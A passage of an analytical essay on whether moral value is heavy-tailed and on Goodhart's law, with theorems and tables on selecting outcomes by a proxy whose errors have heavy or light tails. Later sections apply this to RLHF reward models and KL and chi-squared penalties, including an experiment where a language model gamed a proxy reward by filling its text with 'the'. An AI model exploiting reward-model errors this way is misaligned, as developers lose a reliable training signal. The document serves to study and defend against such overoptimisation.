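One hypothesis is that moral value follows a power law across the things people like for their own sake and want to promote, weighted by how strongly they want them. A few of those things would then be many orders of magnitude more valuable than the rest.

The roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would be enough for 430 rats or about 285 million nematodes, tiny worms with 302 neurons each. People disagree about whether the human, the rats or the nematodes would be best, but it would be surprising if all three were about equally good. An advanced civilisation would have stranger options, such as a single mind with a thousand times as many neurons as a human. Evolution shaped brains for survival and reproduction, so it would be quite a coincidence if human brains were the most efficient possible source of anything valuable. If only pleasure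 and suffering matter in themselves, the best use of resources may be "hedonium", matter arranged purely to produce as much pleasure as possible, though hardly anyone wants to fill galaxies with it.

These examples make large differences in efficiency plausible, but they don't specifically support a power law. Human brains could fall short of the optimum by a factor of two or of a trillion. And if morality depends on what we would value after careful reflection, the best uses of resources may not be far better than the rest. Someone whose values grew out of life on Earth might never come to care whether a distant star supports one godlike mind or countless brief moments of bliss, so neither use would be vastly better by that person's standards.

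The power law also needs a cut-off, because a fixed stock of matter and energy can take only finitely many forms, and one of them must be the best. Suppose efficiency ranges from 1 to a million. If the tail index is 1.5, the average efficiency is about 3, or three millionths of the maximum. If the index is 1/2, which gives a much heavier tail, the average is 1,000, or a thousandth of the maximum. The heavier tail brings the average closer to the best because it makes highly efficient uses more common. Typical uses are nearly worthless compared with the best only if the maximum is very high and uses near it are rare.

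### Extremity of the best

MacAskill and Guive Assadi define a similar hypothesis more exactly in *Beyond Existential Risk*. They call it "extremity of the best", and they use "valorium" as a name for whatever produces the most moral value per unit of resources. Let $D$ be the probability distribution over the efficiency of future uses of resources that present evidence best supports, assuming no near-term extinction. They compare two parts of it:

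- $D^*$ contains the uses with positive value that are less than 90% as efficient as the 99.9th percentile of $D$.
- $D^\circ$ contains the uses that are at least 90% as efficient as the most efficient use in $D$.

The hypothesis is that the average efficiency in the first group is less than a thousandth of the average in the second:

$$E[D^*] < \frac{E[D^\circ]}{1000}$$

$D$ covers likely uses of resources, which are a minuscule fraction of the possible ones. Almost every possible arrangement of matter is probably worthless, but this is poor evidence about what people will choose to make. MacAskill and Assadi point out that almost no arrangements of matter are functioning cars, yet General Motors reliably makes them.

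They think we can work out only a few other things about the shape of $D$ by reasoning alone. People can use resources to produce suffering, so efficiency can be negative, and $D$ can't be an ordinary Pareto or lognormal distribution. $D$ has a maximum, because physics limits how much computation a given amount of matter and energy can support. It probably also has some extra probability at the top, because some future people will try to maximise the good, and much less extra probability at the bottom.

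They also warn that a heavy tail isn't enough to establish the hypothesis. A heavier tail can even make the condition harder to meet. Suppose the positive part of $D$ is a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1, cut off at some maximum. With an index of 1.5, the hypothesis holds when the maximum is above about 2,800. With an index of 3, which gives a lighter tail, a maximum of about 1,600 is enough. The definition compares the best uses with the others but ignores how likely the best ones are, so the maximum matters most.

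### How intense experiences can get

If pleasure and suffering are all that matter, the hypothesis depends partly on how much better the best experiences can be than ordinary ones. Some people report enormous differences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy love brought him. Fyodor Dostoevsky said that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy. Taken literally, Dostoevsky's remark makes the bliss about a hundred million times as good per second as ordinary life. Forethought's earlier essay treats both remarks as probable hyperbole.

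Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, looked for such differences among ordinary people. They hypothesize that the most intense pleasures and pains people can experience are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest. They used a 2019 survey on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They discarded 13 of the 110 responses because these seemed to come from bots or from people who weren't taking the survey seriously.

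Respondents described their most intense pleasures and pains and rated them on a slider from 0 to 10. They then compared the top two of each. The question for pain was "how many times worse was the single most painful experience" than the second most painful. The median answer was 2 for both pleasure and pain. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy point out that only about six more doublings would cover a factor of a hundred.

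That calculation assumes equal steps, but the step between the top two is usually the largest. If the intensities of a person's experiences are independent and follow a Pareto distribution with index $a$, the ratio of the highest to the second highest satisfies

$$\Pr\left(\frac{X_{(1)}}{X_{(2)}} > r\right) = r^{-a} \quad \text{for } r \ge 1$$

however many experiences the person has had. A median ratio of 2 therefore implies an index of 1. The median ratio of the second to the third is then only 1.41, and of the third to the fourth 1.26, so it typically takes about 57 experiences to span a factor of a hundred.

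An index of 1 would still be a very heavy tail. If intensity had an exponential tail and people remembered a thousand experiences, the most intense would typically exceed the second most intense by only about 10%. So if the answers are roughly accurate, they are good evidence of a heavy tail.

The accuracy of these ratios is doubtful. When Gómez-Emilsson and Percy divided each respondent's top slider score by the second, the result was smaller than the ratio that person had stated in 88% of cases for pleasure and 86% for pain. They suggest that people squeeze a wide range of intense experiences into the top of a 0 to 10 scale. But people may also exaggerate when asked how many times worse something was. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy acknowledge this, as well as errors of memory. They suggest that future surveys define how long an experience lasts, since some respondents may be comparing terrible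 minutes and others terrible months.

They also ran simulations in which the top-to-second ratios fitted a lognormal distribution of experiences better than a normal one. But they first rescaled each set of ratios to run from 0 to 1, so the comparison tested the shape of the distribution of answers rather than the size of the ratios. A few respondents who tend to give big numbers could produce the same shape.

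Other evidence for a wide range comes from people who study pain. The entomologist Justin Schmidt, who rated insect stings from personal experience, judged that ten honey bee stings equal one harvester ant sting, and that ten harvester ant stings equal one bullet ant sting. One reason to expect a narrower range is that intense feelings presumably use energy, so natural selection would have favoured feelings only as strong as needed to change behaviour.

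### What Weber's law shows about pleasure

MacAskill and Assadi's main evidence for a light tail is Weber's law, a regularity in perception. Under this law, the smallest difference people can detect grows in proportion to the intensity they start from (Penconek, 2025, *Weber's Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition*). If someone can barely tell 100 grams from 105, they can barely tell 200 from 210. The law holds roughly for sight, hearing, pressure, smell and taste, and is least accurate for dim light.

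The nineteenth-century psychologist Gustav Fechner added the assumption that every just-noticeable step feels equally large. Sensation then grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. If each step is a 5% increase, a stimulus a thousand times as strong is 142 steps up, and one a million times as strong is only 283 steps up. If pleasure works like this, extreme inputs produce only moderately greater pleasure. By the same calculation as for $\log W$, a Pareto distribution of inputs would give an exponential distribution of pleasure.

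However, Weber's law doesn't establish Fechner's assumption. A strong pain may have to increase by many units before the sufferer can tell that it has become worse. In that case, the range of experience could be enormous even though people notice a change only if it is large enough relative to what they already feel.

The experiments on feelings leave this open. *Pleasant Emotional Feelings Follow One of the Most Basic Psychophysical Laws* (Berkovich and Meiran, 2023) reported that awareness of pleasant feelings obeys Weber's law, but did not find this for unpleasant ones. According to *Bumpy ride ahead*, a paper from the same laboratory, participants in this line of research press a key to report whether a stimulus makes them feel pleasant or unpleasant, and the researchers fit a model of decision-making to the answers and response times. In the follow-up, *Both Pleasant and Unpleasant Emotional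 Feelings Follow Weber's Law* (2024), the result depended on the question. When the researchers asked about "negative feeling", unpleasant feelings followed the law and pleasant ones didn't.

The narrow range of intensities is a more serious limitation. PsyPost's *Intriguing new study reveals positive emotions follow a classical psychophysical law* notes that the 2023 study had a very small sample, almost all young women, and that pictures can evoke only a limited range of emotion. Such experiments reveal little about how people feel at the birth of a child, let alone about minds designed for bliss.

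MacAskill and Assadi suggest that the two kinds of evidence could be reconciled if pleasure grows logarithmically within each type of experience but varies enormously between types. In their example, newborn twins might give a parent less than twice the joy of a single baby, but the joy of even one baby could be vastly greater than the pleasure of ice cream.

### Choices between long good lives and brief bliss

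Another approach is to ask what people would give up for the best possible experience. MacAskill and Assadi describe two choices in which the safe option is ten years that are continuously as good as the best experiences of one's life:

| | Alternative to the safe option | How many times as good the best possible experience must be to match it |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | A 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, otherwise ten years with a net welfare of 0 | 1,000 |
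| Second choice | Three days of the best possible experience, then a net welfare of 0 for the rest of the ten years | About 1,200 |

They find that the safe option seems better in both cases, or at least not clearly worse. This suggests that the best possible experiences aren't more than a thousand times as good as the best ones people have now. The second choice is more informative because it doesn't involve risk, whereas a preference for the safe option in the first could reflect the same caution that makes a guaranteed common-sense utopia attractive.

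But the comparison sets a demanding standard. If the best moments of a person's life are 100 times as good as an average moment, and the best possible experience is 50 times as good as those best moments, then the best possible experience is 5,000 times as good as an average moment. Someone with those views should still choose the safe option in both cases. The precise hypothesis compares the best uses of resources with the average of other likely uses. Future people might make those other uses far better than an average moment today, or hardly better at all.

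People may also be unable to imagine what they are turning down. MacAskill and Assadi give an evolutionary reason to expect that experiences better than any human has had are possible. An animal can be killed in minutes and lose all its future offspring, but it can't gain anything as important in that time, so evolution made terrible pain easier to induce than great joy. A mind with a different origin might be able to feel joy as extreme as the worst human pain.

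### Other theories of welfare and the cost of a mind

On other theories of welfare, it's harder to say what would count as evidence. Suppose welfare consists in getting what one wants, and someone creates a being that desires a wonderful life vastly more than it desires the best human life. The wonderful life might satisfy that being enormously more than a good human life satisfies us. Or it might satisfy the being about as much as a good human life satisfies us, and a life like ours would satisfy the being much less than it does us. To decide between these descriptions, we would need to compare the strength of desires across different minds, and there is no agreed way to do that.

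Objective-list theories hold that things such as friendship, knowledge and the appreciation of beauty are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. MacAskill and Assadi see no obvious way to tell whether the deepest possible appreciation of the most beautiful possible object is a thousand times better than an ordinary person's appreciation of a sunset.

Efficiency is value divided by resources, so it depends on how many resources a mind needs as well as on how intense its experiences are. If one kind of mind has experiences ten times as good as another's and needs a hundredth of the energy, it is a thousand times as efficient. Even if every satisfied being counted equally, the best use of resources might be to create very large numbers of beings that need few resources to be satisfied. The best uses of resources could therefore be far better than the rest even if the range of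 possible intensities is narrow.

### Value as a product of several factors

The best futures could also be rare because they have to get many things right at once. Forethought suggests that value might be a product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A future of happy, free clones would then fall far short of the best, and so would a future of happy, varied drones engineered to serve. Similarly, a person with good relationships, physical health and material comfort but severe depression may be much closer in wellbeing to the average person than to someone for whom everything goes well.

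A single low factor is enough to make a product small, even when the other factors are high. The scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.021.

Forethought's simple model has five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1:

$$V = U_1 U_2 U_3 U_4 U_5, \qquad E[V] = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 0.031$$

The negative logarithm of each factor has an exponential distribution, and adding five of these gives

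$$\Pr(V > x) = 1 - x \sum_{k=0}^{4} \frac{(-\ln x)^k}{k!}$$

The median is 0.009, the 75th percentile is 0.034 and the 99.9th is 0.48. Forethought calls 0.48 the best feasible future, but its definition uses the 99.99th percentile, which is 0.64. This changes whether the moral view counts as "fussy", which the essay defines as fewer than about 1% of futures achieving at least half the value of the best feasible one. The share of futures that achieve this is 1.6% if the best is 0.48, but only 0.6% if it is 0.64.

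In this model, near-best futures are rare but not a thousand times better than the others. If we treat the product as the efficiency of a use of resources and apply the test for extremity of the best, the top group is only about 30 times as efficient as the rest. The model would need ten factors for that ratio to reach a thousand. The product's upper tail isn't heavy either, because no factor can exceed 1. Forethought expects efficiency to be heavy-tailed, but a product is heavy-tailed only if its factors can be very large, as they can when their product is lognormally distributed.

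The results are also sensitive to two assumptions, that the factors are independent and that they can't make up for each other:

| How the five factors combine | Mean | Median | 99.99th percentile | Futures worth at least half of that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product, all independent | 0.031 | 0.009 | 0.64 | 0.6% |
| Product, three always equal and the other two always equal | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.97 | 3.6% |
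| Product, all five always equal | 0.17 | 0.031 | 0.9995 | 13% |
| Fifth root of the product, all independent | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.91 | 35% |
| Average, all independent | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 62% |

The factors seem likely to be somewhat positively correlated, since a society wise enough to treat one group of beings well is probably more likely than average to treat others well too. But even if the factors were perfectly correlated, the median future would have only 3% of the best feasible value, so assuming independence doesn't account for most of the gap. Some factors may also conflict. For example, a society that lets people do almost anything they like might find it harder to prevent all suffering.

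Substitution makes a larger difference. If great happiness can fully make up for a lack of diversity, an average is a better model than a product, and most futures achieve at least half of the best feasible value. But an average allows too much substitution for anyone who thinks a world with no happiness is worthless, however diverse it is.

The fifth root fits that thought, because it is zero whenever any factor is zero. It also ranks all futures in the same order as the product, but it places mediocre futures much closer to perfect ones. A future that scores 0.5 on every factor is worth 0.5 on the fifth root and 0.031 on the product. Since choices between gambles define the value scale, defenders of the product need to explain why a 4% chance of a perfect future, with extinction otherwise, is better than that mediocre future for certain. Examples of single flaws that spoil everything don't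 explain this, because the fifth root fits them too.

The choice of uniform factors also matters. If each factor fell between 0.5 and 1 instead, the worst possible future would be as valuable as the average one in the original model. And because the factors can't be negative, the model leaves out futures worse than extinction.

### Why MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic

In the earlier Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse think it likely that a few uses of resources are far more efficient than the rest. They note that wealth, city sizes, citations of scientific papers and the cost-effectiveness of health programmes all have heavy tails. This is weak evidence about the intrinsic value of future minds, since money and health programmes are means to other ends. In the later essay, MacAskill and Assadi instead recommend agnosticism. In *Against Maxipok*, their summary of that essay, they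 say that the hypothesis "isn't obviously wrong, but we wouldn't bet on it".

The earlier essay also argues that if someone is unsure whether efficiency has a heavy tail, the distribution they get by averaging over the possibilities has one. That is true of a probability distribution on a single scale, but here people are also unsure about the scale, so the result depends on what they hold fixed. Suppose someone gives equal credence to the best use being 10 times as efficient as an ordinary one and to its being 10,000 times as efficient. If an ordinary use is worth 1 in both cases, the expected value of the best use is 5,005 times as high. If instead the best use is worth 1 in both cases, an ordinary use has an expected value of about 0.05, and the expected value of the best use is only about 20 times as high.

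MacAskill and Assadi have a further objection to holding the ordinary use fixed. Someone who takes seriously a view on which the best use is a thousand times better than most others should also give some credence to a factor of a hundred thousand. It seems unreasonable to be a hundred times more confident in the first view than in the second, but unless they are, the second contributes at least as much to the expected value of the best use. The same reasoning applies to a factor of ten billion and to ever larger factors, so the expected value grows without limit, as in the St Petersburg game. Physical limits on computation don't obviously stop the series, because nobody knows how much value a unit of computation can produce.

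## Selecting hard on a measure whose errors are independent of value

If a few outcomes are far better than the rest, it is worth searching for them. But nobody can observe moral value directly, so we have to search using a proxy, such as a rating or an estimate. A proxy can track value well across ordinary outcomes and still mislead someone who searches hard for the highest score.

This is the subject of Goodhart's law. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, citation counts may be a fair guide to the quality of a scientist's work until universities start using them to decide whom to hire.

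The law as worded doesn't specify how bad the results will be. Hard selection on a flawed measure might achieve slightly less than it could have, or nothing at all. In a simple model, which of these happens depends on how heavy the tails of value and error are.

### The model

Each possible outcome has a true value $V$ and an error $X$, and the proxy is their sum:

$$U = V + X$$

The optimizer discards every outcome with a score below some threshold $t$ and picks one of the rest at random. Optimizing harder means raising $t$. We want to know how the expected value of the chosen outcome, $E[V \mid U \ge t]$, changes as $t$ grows.

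The results below assume that the error is independent of value, so knowing how good an outcome is doesn't help predict how badly the proxy misjudges it. Real errors are often linked to value, which can make the results much worse. With independence, selection can't do harm on average, because for any given error $x$, an outcome passes if $V \ge t - x$, and discarding the lowest values can't lower the average. At worst, the average $V$ falls back to that of an outcome chosen at random. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a 2023 post that set out the model, uses "catastrophic" in this limited sense.

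The model's probability distribution over outcomes describes where the optimizer's candidates come from, and it need not match how likely each outcome is to happen in the world. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) consider a large set of proposals, such as research papers, strategic plans or neural networks. For networks, the distribution might cover whatever 100,000 steps of training produce from a random start. The 2023 post gives the example of drawing random documents and keeping those that people rate highly. A review appended to the post criticizes it for never explaining what the distribution means, and suggests that it might be a prior that favours simple solutions.

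How heavy a tail is therefore depends on where the candidates come from. The same human raters could make light-tailed errors when rating plans written by careful colleagues and heavy-tailed errors when rating random strings of text, a few of which are extraordinarily persuasive.

Real optimizers also don't pick at random from everything above a threshold. Training a neural network, for example, favours some high-scoring solutions over others for reasons unrelated to the score. The theorems hold exactly in the model, but they apply to a real search only to the extent that the model describes it accurately.

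### Normal value and normal error

Suppose that $V$ and $X$ are both normal with mean 0 and standard deviations $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_X$. Then

$$E[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}\, u$$

If value and error are equally spread out, each extra point of score raises expected value by half a point. If error is twice as spread out as value, each extra point raises it by a fifth of a point. In both cases, expected value rises in proportion to the score, without limit.

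Suppose both standard deviations are 1 and the optimizer keeps only the top one in a million outcomes as ranked by the proxy. Their average value is 3.5, compared with 4.9 if it had selected on $V$ itself, so the proxy loses some of the possible gain but is still very useful.

Goodhart's law holds here in a weak form. The correlation between score and value is 0.71 across all outcomes, but about 0.18 within the top millionth by score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that in the normal case this correlation falls to zero as selection gets stricter, though extremely slowly. The score becomes a poor guide to which of the selected outcomes is best, but on average they are still much better than the rest.

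### Why a light-tailed error is harmless

Large errors are so rare under a normal distribution that the optimizer can't rely on them. An error of more than 10 standard deviations is about 15,000 times less likely than one of more than 9. An outcome that is one unit better needs one unit less error to reach a given score, which makes it much more likely to reach a high one.

Kwa and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Suppose the error's tail falls so fast that

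$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \frac{\Pr(X > t+1)}{\Pr(X > t)} = 0$$

Then for any $V$ that is independent of $X$ and has a finite mean and no upper bound, $E[V \mid U > t]$ grows without bound as $t$ does.

1. Choose any level of value $c$. Because $V$ has no upper limit, there is some probability $p$ above zero that $V$ exceeds $c + 1$.
2. To reach a score of $t$, an outcome with $V$ below $c$ needs an error of more than $t - c$. For an outcome with $V$ above $c + 1$, an error of $t - c - 1$ is enough.
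3. Among the selected outcomes, the ratio of the first kind to the second is therefore at most

$$\frac{1}{p} \times \frac{\Pr(X > t - c)}{\Pr(X > t - c - 1)}$$

4. This ratio goes to zero as $t$ grows, so outcomes worse than $c$ disappear from the selection. Since $c$ could be any number, expected value has no limit.

Selecting for higher scores can keep raising expected value even if value doesn't have a heavier tail than the error. If both are normal and the error's standard deviation is ten times that of value, each extra point of score raises expected value by about a hundredth of a point, however high the score already is.

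An exponential error is light-tailed but doesn't meet the theorem's condition. If its rate is 1, the error is $1/e$ times as likely to exceed $t+1$ as to exceed $t$, however large $t$ is. The advantage of a better outcome therefore stays constant instead of growing. If $V$ is normal with a standard deviation of 1, hard selection raises its average from 0 to a limit of 1.

### Why a heavy-tailed error can absorb all the selection

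If the error follows a power law, an extra unit of value hardly improves an outcome's chance of passing a high threshold. For example, if the error is Pareto with index 2, it is 19% less likely to exceed 10 than to exceed 9, but only 0.2% less likely to exceed 1,000 than to exceed 999.

The second theorem of Kwa and colleagues makes three assumptions besides independence:

- $V$ has a finite mean.
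- $X$ is subexponential, as Pareto and lognormal errors are.
- The tail of $V$ is lighter than the tail of $X$ by more than a factor of $t$. Formally, for some $p$ above 1,

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \frac{t^p \Pr(V > t)}{\Pr(X > t)} = 0$$

Under these assumptions,

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} E[V \mid U \ge t] = E[V]$$

However hard the optimizer selects, it ends up with outcomes that are, on average, as good as unselected ones.

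The proof sorts the selected outcomes by value, using a boundary $h(t)$ that grows very slowly with $t$. Nearly all of them have a value between $-h(t)$ and $h(t)$. Over such a short range the error's tail is almost flat, so the threshold barely favours the better outcomes over the worse ones, and $V$ keeps its original distribution. The proof then has to show that the remaining outcomes don't matter:

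- If $V$ is below $-h(t)$, the outcome needs an even larger error than usual, and such low values were rare to begin with.
- If $V$ is between $h(t)$ and $t - h(t)$, value and error both have to be fairly large. This is much less likely than one huge error.
- If $V$ is above $t - h(t)$, value supplies nearly the whole score. These outcomes are extremely good, but the third assumption makes them so rare that they add nothing to the average in the limit.

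If value instead has a sufficiently heavier tail than the error, the same argument applies with the roles exchanged, and high scores come almost entirely from value.

Kwa and colleagues also simulated a slightly different form of selection, in which they drew $N$ outcomes and kept the one with the highest score. They raised $N$ from 1 to 65,536. Wherever the error had a standard deviation, they made the standard deviation of value twice as large, so the proxy was good in ordinary conditions. With normal errors, the value of the selected outcome rose steadily with $N$. With lognormal errors and errors from two heavy-tailed t-distributions, it rose at first and then fell, in most cases from an $N$ of a few hundred or thousand. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite mean, selection never noticeably raised value.

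Because of the initial rise, someone who tested a proxy under moderate selection would find that selecting harder improved outcomes, and might have no warning that the improvement was about to stop.

### When both tails are power laws

The third assumption requires more than an error with a heavier tail than value. To see why, let value $V$ and error $X$ both be Pareto with a minimum of 1. Value has index $a$ and error has index $b$, where $a > b$, so the error has the heavier tail.

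An outcome can score above a high threshold $t$ because of a huge error, which has a probability of about $t^{-b}$, or because of a huge value, which has a probability of about $t^{-a}$. Value is therefore responsible for a share of about $t^{b-a}$ of the high scores, and this share shrinks to zero. But the outcomes in question have an average value of $\frac{a}{a-1}\,t$, which grows with the threshold. Their contribution to expected value is

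$$t^{b-a} \times \frac{a}{a-1}\, t = \frac{a}{a-1}\, t^{1+b-a}$$

This vanishes if $a$ is greater than $b + 1$ and grows without limit if $a$ is less than $b + 1$. The next table uses an error with index 2. The "share" columns give the proportion of selected outcomes whose value alone exceeds the threshold.

| Threshold | Average $V$, $a = 3.5$ | Share, $a = 3.5$ | Average $V$, $a = 2.5$ | Share, $a = 2.5$ |
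|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.40 | – | 1.67 | – |
| 10 | 1.93 | 2.2% | 4.92 | 16% |
| 100 | 1.55 | 0.1% | 16.6 | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 1.41 | 0.0001% | 167 | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.40 | 0.0000001% | 1,667 | 0.1% |

With an index of 3.5, average value rises a little and then returns to where it started. The best threshold is quite low, and even a threshold of 10 admits only about 1.4% of outcomes. With an index of 2.5, average value grows with the square root of the threshold. The boundary between these cases is an index of exactly 3, where the rare extreme outcomes always contribute about 1.5 to the average. Selection then doubles the average from 1.5 to 3 but raises it no further.

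In both columns of averages, a high score is almost always due to error. With an index of 2.5 and a threshold of a million, 999 in 1,000 selected outcomes score high because of error, and the median value is about 1.32, the same as without selection. The average is 1,667 because the remaining 1 in 1,000 is worth about 1.67 million.

So whether selection has worked depends on whether one looks at the expected result or the typical one. Someone who selects a single outcome will almost certainly be disappointed. If $V$ is a value function, this doesn't matter, because the expected result is excellent. But people who reject fanaticism distrust long shots of this kind, and if $V$ had an upper limit, the expected result would stop growing.

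El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the same case but look at the correlation between score and value among the selected outcomes. They conclude that it turns negative whenever the error has the heavier tail, so a higher score would indicate a worse outcome. This seems too strong, because the constant in their formula has the sign they need only if $a$ exceeds $b$ by more than 1, the same boundary as for the average. If the gap is smaller, the rare outcomes with huge values keep the correlation positive.

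Selecting harder can keep improving the result until selection is extreme. In one of the paper's examples, value has a tail index of 6, the error has a tail index of 2.5, and the error's standard deviation is 1/256 of value's. The result keeps improving until the optimizer is keeping about one outcome in four million.

### A limit on value gives no protection

Heavy-tailed errors are a problem even for people who think value is bounded. Errors overwhelm a bounded value function most easily, because the chance that value exceeds the limit is zero, so the third assumption always holds.

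Suppose that an outcome is either good, with $V = 1$, or worthless, with $V = 0$, and that 1% of outcomes are good. A good outcome passes the threshold if its error exceeds $t - 1$, and a worthless one if its error exceeds $t$. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a selected outcome is good is

$$\Pr(V = 1 \mid U > t) = \frac{0.01 \Pr(X > t-1)}{0.01 \Pr(X > t-1) + 0.99 \Pr(X > t)}$$

| Threshold | Normal error, standard deviation 1 | Pareto error, index 2 | Exponential error, rate 1 | Exponential error, rate 5 |
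|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.6% | 3.9% | 2.7% | 60% |
| 5 | 53% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 60% |
| 10 | 99.3% | 1.2% | 2.7% | 60% |
| 100 | almost exactly 100% | 1.02% | 2.7% | 60% |

With a normal error, hard selection finds a good outcome almost every time. With a Pareto error, the chance falls back to 1%, the same as choosing at random. Exponential errors lie in between. A good outcome is always $e^{\lambda}$ times as likely to pass as a worthless one, where $\lambda$ is the rate, so the chance settles at 2.7% for a rate of 1 (a factor of 2.7) and 60% for a rate of 5 (a factor of 148). A higher rate means smaller errors, which raise the chance where it settles if errors are exponential, but only affect how hard one has to select if they are normal.

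El-Mhamdi and Hoang found the same pattern when value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. As selection gets stricter, expected value rises to a plateau if the error is exponential, but rises and then falls back to the unselected average of one half if the error follows a power law. They warn that selection in the power-law case can become counterproductive once the selected share is smaller than roughly the ratio of the error's standard deviation to value's. A proxy with a correlation of 0.99 with value would then be safe only for picking about the top 14%, and picking the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

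They also report a puzzling numerical result: with a lognormal error, expected value rises, falls and then rises again to a new high. They couldn't prove this and doubt the reliability of the computation. Any second rise must be temporary, because a lognormal error is subexponential and value is bounded, so the theorem of Kwa and colleagues implies that expected value eventually returns to one half.

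Capping the score doesn't help with this kind of selection either. If every score above 100 counts as 100, the optimizer picks at random among the options that score at least 100, as it would with a threshold of 100. The cap only prevents harder selection than that, and in the Pareto example 100 is already far too high a threshold.

A proxy whose errors have a light tail does help. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* applies this to a proposal to have AI systems write plans for AI safety research and to keep those that human judges rate most highly. If the quality of plans has a light tail, the judges' errors must not have a heavy one, but if quality has a heavy tail, the errors can have one too, as long as it isn't much heavier. Since nobody knows which kind of tail quality has, the post recommends aiming for light-tailed errors. Formal proofs are a promising case, because a computer can check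 them efficiently.

### Why a KL penalty does not stop heavy-tailed error

Developers of language models face this problem when they train a model on human feedback. They first train a reward model to predict which outputs people prefer, and then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy, so they usually add a charge for departing from the original model, known as the base policy. The quantity to maximise is

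$$E_\pi[U] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ and $\pi(y)$ are the probabilities that the original and the new model give to an output $y$, $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is meant to keep the new model close to the original, in the hope that the reward model will then score its outputs reliably.

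The weakness of a KL penalty is that it grows only with the logarithm of how much more common an output becomes. Suppose that scores under the base policy are Pareto with index 3, so that one output in $10^{18}$ scores above a million. A new policy produces such outputs one time in 10,000 and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by about 150, but its KL divergence from the base policy is only 0.003 because it rarely does anything unusual. If it instead produces outputs that score above a billion, one time in 10 million, the average rises by the same 150 and the divergence is less than 0.000005. Kwa and colleagues prove that for every heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small divergence. If the high scores are due to error and value has a light tail, the average value of the outputs hardly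 changes. With an exponential distribution of scores with mean 1, by contrast, raising the average by 150 requires a divergence of at least 145.

The penalty works when value and error are independent and both light-tailed. If value also has no upper limit, the best policy achieves ever higher expected value as developers reduce $\beta$.

The result for heavy tails shows that some policies have high scores and no extra value, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that score and divergence would both grow, in which case value could grow too. The reward models they measured also appeared light-tailed, so to produce the failure they had to add a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared in an output. They then trained a small language model while adjusting the penalty to keep the divergence near a fixed target. The proxy reward passed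 a billion, and the model's text filled up with "the".

### Penalties that grow faster

Other penalties charge much more for making rare outputs common. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio of the two probabilities instead of its logarithm:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = E_\pi\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - 1\right]$$

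In the example with index 3, moving from scores above a million to scores above a billion cuts the KL divergence by a factor of nearly 700 but raises the chi-squared divergence from $10^{10}$ to $10^{13}$.

They also prove a guarantee that doesn't require independent errors. Let $r$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and measure both rewards in standard deviations under that policy. Then

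$$\text{true improvement} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy improvement} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

If $r$ is 0.9 and the divergence is 1, any proxy improvement of more than 0.44 standard deviations guarantees that the true reward has improved too. This holds only if the standard deviations are finite, so it doesn't cover a power-law error with an index of 2 or less.

Their test on a language model used a larger reward model in place of the true reward. Training without a penalty cut this reward from 16.4 to 9.2. With each penalty at its best setting, the reward rose to 16.9 under chi-squared and 16.8 under KL. The KL penalty prevented the damage almost as well as the chi-squared penalty, as one would expect if the errors weren't very heavy-tailed.

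Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study a wider family, the Rényi divergences, which average a power of the probability ratio. They prove that capping a policy's Rényi divergence bounds its average score, provided that the tail of the scores falls at least as fast as $e^{-x^\theta}$ for some positive $\theta$, up to scale. This condition covers some heavy tails, but not the lognormal or the Pareto. For a power law with index $b$, a standard inequality gives a similar bound if the order of the divergence, which sets the power, is above $b/(b-1)$. For an index of 3, the order must be above 1.5, and heavier tails require a higher order.

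A bound on the score does not guarantee value. Zhang and colleagues also find that picking the best of $n$ outputs limits inflation of the score, since the score grows no faster than about $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$. Suppose value is normally distributed and the error's tail is $e^{-\sqrt{x}}$, so $\theta$ is 1/2. The best of a million outputs then scores only around 190. But this error is subexponential and its tail is much heavier than value's, so as $n$ grows, the expected value of the selected output falls back toward that of an output picked at random.

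## Selecting hard when errors and value are linked

When errors are independent of value, selection at worst has no effect on average. But the errors of real proxies are rarely independent of value. If the outcomes that a proxy overrates most tend to be bad, selection can do harm even when tails are light.

Selecting on a proxy causes trouble when its errors differ between good and bad outcomes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the contrasting example of a proxy that misjudges every outcome by the same amount. This proxy ranks outcomes exactly as true value does, so selecting on it is harmless however large the error is.

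### Why errors depend on value

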